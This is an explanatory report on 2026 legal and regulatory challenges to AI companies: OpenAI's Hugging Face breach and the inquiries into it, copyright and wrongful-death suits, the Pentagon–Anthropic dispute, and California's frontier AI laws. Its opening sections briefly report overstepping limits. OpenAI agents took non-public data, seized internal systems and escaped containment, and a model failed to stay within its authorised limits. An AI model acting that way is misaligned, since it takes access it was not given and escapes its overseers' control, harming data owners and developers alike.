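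Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator's letter is only a request, but a Senate committee can subpoena documents or sworn testimony, and the Senate can go to court if a witness refuses. No committee can fine OpenAI or order it to change its tests, so an inquiry by itself can produce at most a public record and a proposal for a new law.

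Australia has a direct interest because, according to California, OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Myrow identifies one target as a health statistics portal. Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, and Parliament can punish refusal as contempt. But Parliament would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco, so a hearing in Canberra would depend heavily on OpenAI's willingness to take part. The Australian government does own the systems that the agents entered, so, like Hugging Face, it can examine its own records without OpenAI's help.

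Only California's case could directly result in both an order requiring OpenAI to change its testing and a financial penalty for what has already happened. The FTC might obtain a similar order covering several companies, but it would first have to finish its investigation and then sue or settle.

### Changes without an order

OpenAI had made several costly decisions before Bonta sued:

- On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.
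- In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- After the September escape, it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.
- It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

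Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI made the first two of its decisions before Bonta announced his investigation, so his legal powers cannot be the whole explanation. The company had its own reasons to stop, since its agents had also gained control of parts of its internal systems, and a company that cannot contain a model risks losing its research as well as its reputation. The later decisions are harder to explain. By the end of September OpenAI faced state, federal and Senate investigations, and it may have been trying to show that nobody needed to force it to act. That would still be an effect of outside pressure, but it is impossible to distinguish from ordinary caution without internal documents.

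OpenAI deserves credit for these pauses, which delayed products in a very competitive market and which no regulator had ordered. But OpenAI decided what to pause and for how long. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement to do so.

Few people can check whether a training run has stopped. Employees would know, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. Cloud suppliers can see how much computing power a customer uses, but not necessarily what it is for. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but it does not have to tell the public when it does.

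Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators, who could do better if they have continuous access to training records and staff. The pledges leave open who chooses the evaluators, what they can publish and whether a company can end their access after an unwelcome finding. An evaluator might also be able to confirm that a pause was real but not to extend it. The White House agreement that the main AI companies signed the same month includes outside auditors, but it is nonbinding, according to NPR.

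A settlement with California could make OpenAI's pledge harder to withdraw, because OpenAI would need the state's consent or a judge's permission to change the terms. The settlement could name the evaluators, give them the access METR has asked for, and require them to report to the attorney general. It could also require OpenAI to get the evaluators' written approval before restarting a test that it stopped after an escape.

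## Lawsuits for damages: authors and the families of chatbot users

California's suit over the Hugging Face breach could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it won't compensate anyone for what the agents did. People who have suffered a loss can sue an AI company for damages themselves. Authors have done best so far. In July 2026 a judge approved Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion for pirating their books. Families who blame chatbots for a child's death have reached undisclosed settlements with Character.AI, which then went bankrupt, and many others are still suing OpenAI.

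### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024, accusing it of training Claude on pirated copies of their books. Copying a whole book normally requires the copyright owner's permission. US law makes an exception for "fair use", and courts apply it more readily when the copier has made something substantially new.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, removing the bindings and scanning the pages. But Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", whether or not it would train on them. Alsup found that this violated the authors' rights, according to The Indian Express'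 *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

The authors got much of their case from discovery. Their original complaint concerned a dataset called Books3, and they later learned from Anthropic's records how much the company had taken from two larger pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

### The arithmetic behind the settlement

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with essentially the same claim, and the result binds everyone who doesn't opt out. A judge first has to certify the class, which Alsup did in July 2025 for the owners of books in the two large collections. He left out Books3 because its books were too hard to identify from its records. After the lawyers removed duplicates and books not registered for copyright in time, about 482,000 works remained.

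Owners of registered works can claim damages without proving that they lost any sales. The law sets these damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,000 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $361.5 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.3 billion |

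The settlement pays about 2 per cent of the highest possible award and four times the ordinary minimum. Legal fees of $101.6 million take about $210 from each work's share, and many authors must split the rest with a publisher.

The Indian Express puts the possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $200 billion would require more than 1.3 million works at the highest rate, far more than the final list contains. But Anthropic agreed to settle before the lawyers had finished that list, so it may have feared a longer one.

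A jury would probably not have awarded the maximum for every book, but even $30,000 a book would have cost Anthropic more than the $13 billion it raised from investors in September 2025. The trial was due that December. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class certification, but the trial might have come before that review, and a company that loses at trial usually has to provide security for the full award while it appeals. Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025.

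The authors also faced a risk, since the appeals court could have broken up the class or a jury could have awarded the minimum damages. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, rejected objections to the size of the settlement as "not grounded in a realistic assessment" of what a trial might bring.

An author with one book who sued alone could have won at most $150,000. Anthropic could easily have paid that, and it might not have covered the author's legal costs. Class certification combined hundreds of thousands of small claims into one large enough to threaten the company. About 350 authors opted out, hoping to win more by themselves, and some have filed their own suits.

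### What changed about training

Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). It does not have to withdraw or retrain any model trained on them, and it does not need the authors' permission to keep training on books it buys.

The settlement does give developers a strong reason to buy their books. If a second-hand copy costs $20, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 works for less than $10 million. But an author who objects to training itself gains only the sale of one more copy.

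Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the ruling on training "remains the law today". That overstates the ruling's authority, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts and the settlement ended the chance of an appeal. Two days after Alsup ruled, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a separate case. But he wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for the originals.

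In terms of the four steps, the authors got information, a hearing and a binding settlement. The Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reported that owners had claimed payment for about 91 per cent of the books by July 2026. The payment was for how Anthropic acquired the books, and the company kept control of how it trains its models.

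### Garcia v. Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming a close relationship with one of its chatbots. She alleged that the company failed to prevent the relationship and did not respond adequately when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

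The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The word "product" matters because manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful, whereas a person injured by a service generally has to prove carelessness. Conway's distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of design. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager, because the reply is text, but the company made that text more or less likely when it trained the model.

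In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the defendants agreed to settle it and four other cases from New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The parties did not disclose the terms.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The families' settlements were still neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, which cites Reuters. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal and regulatory trouble among other things, so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause.

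In December Character.ai announced two sales. A new company called Smirks and Pangs would buy the app for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would pay $20 million to license some of the technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge still had to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 December. Together they would raise $44.7 million, about as much as the company had been losing every five months, and the families would have to compete with other creditors for the money.

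Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is nine times the price of its licence, and the money goes to the staff rather than the creditors. Attorneys general representing 41 states objected that the hiring had discouraged other bidders. Disney and the former employees had negotiated a release from legal claims. The judge did not approve it but let the sale process continue. The families can still seek payment from Google, which is not bankrupt, but outsiders don't know how much of the settlement Google agreed to pay.

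### The suits over ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Similar suits followed, and a San Francisco court has grouped twelve of them for joint handling. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and has to prove its own facts. Grouping the cases mainly spares the families from repeating the same discovery and legal arguments.

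OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. The same problem arises with Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself. His estate says ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit proceed alongside a separate one from his mother's estate, reasoning that the chatbot's role in his death was a different question from its role in hers (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

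The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, have a more direct chain of events to prove. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medication over about 25 days, and that she died two days after her last dose. OpenAI could still answer that sudden death in epilepsy also happens to people who take their medication.

The Wans' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the rules' ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less force. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to for prescriptions. This seems a clever argument, because it uses a document that OpenAI published voluntarily as evidence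 that a safer design was available.

### A product or protected speech

In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product. It also says that it can't be liable for a criminal's use of factual information, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument has some force, since nobody would expect to win damages from the publisher of an encyclopedia that a murderer had read. But an encyclopedia cannot detect who is reading it or why, whereas the widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT "defectively failed to connect the dots" across the gunman's conversations.

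Plaintiffs can draw on recent litigation over social media. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user. The companies had relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the user, regardless of what the posts contained, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Section 230 is a weaker defense for chatbot companies, because a chatbot like ChatGPT writes its own replies, but the First Amendment may be a stronger one, because chatbots produce almost nothing but words. Meta expects to win on appeal, and higher courts could still reject the distinction between design and content.

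### Changes before any judgment

No injury suit against Character.AI or OpenAI had produced a final judgment by early December 2026, but both companies had changed their products. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued, and released them within a month. It later added a system that estimates users' ages and a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

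The speed of OpenAI's announcement suggests that the Raines' suit at least hastened the controls. Character.AI's decision is harder to attribute to the lawsuits because legislators and regulators were also pressing the company, though the lawsuits had helped alert them. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets as AI startup files* (2026) credits the suits with prompting new chatbot bills in California.

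OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from the consumer app in February 2026, one day after Bowen Wan's death. The company had a commercial reason to remove it, because few people still chose the model.

### Suits by governments

State attorneys general can avoid the problem of proving causation because consumer protection laws generally require them to show that a company misled the public, not that a chatbot caused a particular death.

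| Who sued OpenAI in 2026 | Date | Main claims | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Deceptive marketing, a dangerous and addictive design | Orders to stop; personal liability for Sam Altman |
| British Columbia and a school district | 21 September | Negligence, a defective product, aiding a mass shooting | Compensation and an injunction |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | Misleading claims about safety, harm to children | Civil penalties and injunctions; in some states, deletion of children's data |
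| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive marketing, inadequate safeguards | Civil penalties and an injunction |

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October each filed in their own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026)). OpenAI therefore has to defend itself under eight sets of rules, and a win in Iowa would not end the case in Idaho. The company says it has introduced protections for young users and would rather work with states on industry-wide rules (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

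British Columbia has to prove much more in its lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's account the previous June but had not told the police. Altman apologised for this in April, and the company says its later rules would have required a report. The province wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and says one telephone call could have prevented the attack (Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). To win on that point, it has to show that the police would have acted on the call and that their action would still have made a difference eight months later.

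It also has to show that OpenAI had a duty to make the call. Since a 1976 decision, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously threatens someone. In related suits by the victims' families, OpenAI says this standard should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The families' lawyers allege that the company stayed silent because reporting one user would have meant reporting thousands. If true, this helps both sides, because it suggests that OpenAI put its convenience first, but also that a duty to warn could swamp the police with reports about people who would never hurt anyone.

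The province says it sued in San Francisco because OpenAI made the decision there. Discovery could also compel OpenAI to show the province the killer's conversations, which it refused to do, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, and American courts tend to award larger damages. Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* reports that OpenAI has asked for the families' cases to be heard in British Columbia instead.

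### Why some private suits work

The authors had nearly every advantage a private plaintiff could have. They could list the victims book by book, the law set damages for each infringement, one ruling covered them all, and discovery produced records of what Anthropic had downloaded. The families have identifiable victims and can use discovery, but no law sets damages for a harmful conversation. A class action would also work poorly for them because each user's history and conversations were different.

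Arbitration clauses are another obstacle. Many companies' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to join a class action. Character.AI has tried to enforce such a clause against a family whose child had accepted its terms, although minors can often cancel their contracts. The clauses are also less reliable for companies further removed from the user. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration in a case about its dealings with OpenAI, though it got their antitrust claim dismissed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

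People who never agreed to a company's terms normally don't have to arbitrate. Bartz had no contract with Anthropic over her pirated books, and the people shot in Florida had no agreement with OpenAI about the gunman's account. States can also sue over harm to users who did accept the terms. So a company's customers may find it harder to get into open court than strangers do.

Confidential settlements limit what everyone else learns. A judge has to approve a class settlement after a public hearing, so anyone can find out what Anthropic paid and promised. The families who settled with Character.AI may have had good reasons to accept private terms, such as avoiding a trial about a child's death. But other parents cannot learn from those settlements what the company knew, and its competitors cannot tell what a similar case would cost them.

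### Risks that have not hurt anyone yet

To sue for damages, a plaintiff must already have been harmed. If a developer releases a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody has yet used it that way, usually no one has standing to claim compensation. The Supreme Court applied this principle strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages, because a false label that stayed in the bureau's files created only a risk of harm.

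A court can sometimes order a company to stop something before it causes harm, but the person suing normally has to show that they face a real and imminent injury. This is hard when experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and when everyone faces it equally. Attorneys general can often avoid this requirement, as in California's suit over OpenAI's testing.

Waiting until after a disaster has its own problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

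0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

If the company is worth $500 billion, the most it can expect to lose is

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million.

The threat of liability would therefore give the company reason to spend up to $500 million on preventing the disaster, when spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for everyone else. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example of how this can affect people with claims.

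Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover. To address risks beyond that amount, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a modest injury in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The added damages would reflect the larger risk, so companies would pay for some dangers in advance. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and the company could avoid the award by settling privately with the injured person.

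Plaintiffs can also ask for more than money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party verifies that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an order would protect children who have not been harmed. But only the family can decide whether to insist on it, and OpenAI could offer them a larger payment to drop the request.

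## The US Defense Department and Anthropic

Unlike a bereaved family suing OpenAI, Anthropic's challenger in 2026 was much stronger than the company. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal business, and the company sued. By December one court had ruled for Anthropic and another for the department.

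### Two limits on Claude

Most of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should.

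These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. For two years the department did not treat the bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current models made too many mistakes. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned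 only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had banned. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The department objected to a supplier setting the terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had offered to let officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could hardly accept that arrangement in a war.

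On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

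### How a government customer applies pressure

A government that buys AI can influence developers without passing a law. Its mildest method is to set contract terms and buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The order affects the industry much as a statute would, but one official issued it without a vote in Congress, and his successor can cancel it. It also binds only companies that want to sell to the department.

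Excluding a supplier is harsher. An agency that wants to bar a contractor from federal work normally has to give it notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth used two supply-chain laws that let him act faster: one doesn't require those steps, and the other lets a secretary act before completing them when the need is urgent. Exclusion also affects companies outside the dispute, because contractors have to remove the product from their work for the department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures, which the company estimated could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

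Legislation usually regulates every company that does the same thing, whereas an exclusion names one. The US Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person without a trial, but courts have allowed Congress to exclude particular suppliers as a precaution, including the Russian security company Kaspersky.

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Congress passed the Act, but the president chooses when to use it and against whom. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has decided whether the government could demand a version of Claude on terms that Anthropic does not offer. Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation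 treated it as a danger.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because each supply-chain law sends challenges to a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal trial court | A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit |
| Law the department used | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
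| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Practical effect | Blocks the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's wider boycott | Lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors using it in department work |

In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Hegseth announced the designation one business day before Michael wrote the only risk analysis behind it, a four-page memo. In the memo, Michael said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's regulations required a different official, the under secretary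 for intelligence, to assess the risk.

The government's lawyers replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment. Lin did not accept this, because the department had worked under the same limits for two years and was still trying to sign a contract after the designation. She also ruled that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

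Lin then applied the due process test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which had helped Idaho's disabled residents. Anthropic had learned the basis for its designation only after it sued. An earlier hearing would have been useful, because Michael wrongly believed the company could switch off or alter Claude mid-operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might contain hidden faults. Its lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This concern is reasonable, since tests can miss behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI and Google.

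The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, it refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage wartime purchasing.

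The D.C. Circuit's September ruling was based on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The company's good intentions did not matter, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

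The two statutes differ enough that Anthropic could fall under one and not the other, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the statutes' different wording does not explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, which rested on largely the same events. It thought that giving the company a chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision, while Lin thought that better information might have changed his mind.

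The majority's reading is very broad, since developers train nearly every commercial AI model to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is a slight overstatement, because a secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the ruling suggests that judges will not examine such findings closely.

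On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. For now, other agencies can buy Claude and defence contractors can use it for work unrelated to the Defense Department, but the department can keep it out of its own systems and contracts.

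### What rival developers and their staff did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the measures against Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected the same two principles. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Google later accepted terms like those Anthropic had refused.

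Anthropic did not publicly give in to competition, and in October it was still defending both limits. Either side may have softened its position in the contract draft of early March, which Lin's order does not describe. Competition made the refusal less effective, though, because a limit on Claude cannot stop the military from using another company's model for the same task. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

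Still, the department did not find Claude easy to replace. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change, and Michael kept negotiating after OpenAI had signed. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. A developer with a weaker product would have found it harder to refuse the department.

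OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks. Unlike Google's Project Maven protesters, these employees were defending a competitor's right to set limits. They probably risked less, since the brief did not ask their employers to give up any business.

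### Who should decide how the military uses Claude

One argument for the government's position is that a private company should not decide how an elected government uses a lawful tool, because voters can replace a president but not Amodei. If some lawful form of surveillance goes too far, Congress can change the law. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over the lawful military uses of an essential system.

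Another developer could use the same freedom to forbid something most voters want, such as helping to defend an ally. The concern also grows as control over AI becomes more concentrated. One company's refusal is an inconvenience if thirty companies sell equally good models, but if only one has a model that can do the job, its refusal is close to the "veto power" that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. In 2026 Anthropic did not have that power, and it had offered to help the department switch to another provider.

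On the opposing reading, the refusal is a check on government. "Lawful" covers more than many people expect. US agencies have bought commercial data on people's movements without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress might take years to respond, and in the meantime a supplier that refuses to help can slow the government down and make the dispute public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that people seeking power need others to cooperate, and this applies to companies as well as to employees.

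Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to get a hearing before a penalty, but she gave it no right to keep its limits in a government contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer can reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the deal to punish the supplier. Corporate refusal is also a fragile check, because a future Anthropic board could drop the limits, as Google dropped its weapons pledge, without asking anyone outside the company.

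### When the government is the challenger

The Defense Department was an outside challenger in the sense used here because it demanded that Anthropic change a decision about the company's own product. The department knew exactly what Anthropic had decided, and it talked with the chief executive for months. It had no neutral body that could order Anthropic to drop the limits, so it imposed a penalty itself.

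Like Hegseth, Rob Bonta wants a powerful AI company to change its practices. In California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, he filed a complaint against OpenAI under existing laws, and the company can respond before a judge decides whether to impose a penalty. Hegseth announced the penalty against Anthropic on social media, and his department wrote up the reasons afterwards. Bonta says he is protecting the public from unsafe tests, while Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions on what his own department could do.

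Making it easier for the government to overrule AI companies would therefore help both kinds of official. An official with the power to halt the release of a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a developer for criticising the president. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring notice, written reasons and an independent decision before any lasting penalty, while allowing short-term orders in real emergencies. Those steps would slow an honest regulator somewhat, but they would make it much harder to invent a justification after the fact.

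People who dislike Anthropic's politics have reason to want such safeguards too. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, a later administration could try to use it against xAI, on the ground that the company had trained Grok to refuse certain requests.

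## Frontier AI laws and the companies' part in writing them

Bonta and Hegseth both relied on laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. Since 2024, several US states and the EU have adopted laws aimed at frontier developers. These laws could make a company's safety decisions easier to challenge. But the companies have helped shape them, and California's law lets each developer write most of the safety rules it has to follow.

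### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed a safety protocol and a shutdown mechanism before training began. SB 1047 would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a new state board to oversee them.

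OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. A Meta executive, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers the bill would make AI "less safe" and endanger the open models that small businesses rely on, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). *SB 1047* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opens with a public statement from some current and former employees of frontier companies warning about the dangers of the technology. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and later told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

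Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | The state forbids release at an unreasonable risk | The developer writes and publishes its own framework, and must follow it |
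| Shutdown mechanism | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The change to the safety standard matters most. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that a release was too dangerous even if the developer had followed its own procedures. Under SB 53, he can argue only that the company failed to publish something, made a false statement or broke its own rules. The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $500 million on computing power would have risked a $50 million penalty for a first violation, based on the percentages given by the law firm Pillsbury (2024).

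SB 53 itself became weaker days before it passed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen late amendments, nearly all of which narrowed the bill. Legislators:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
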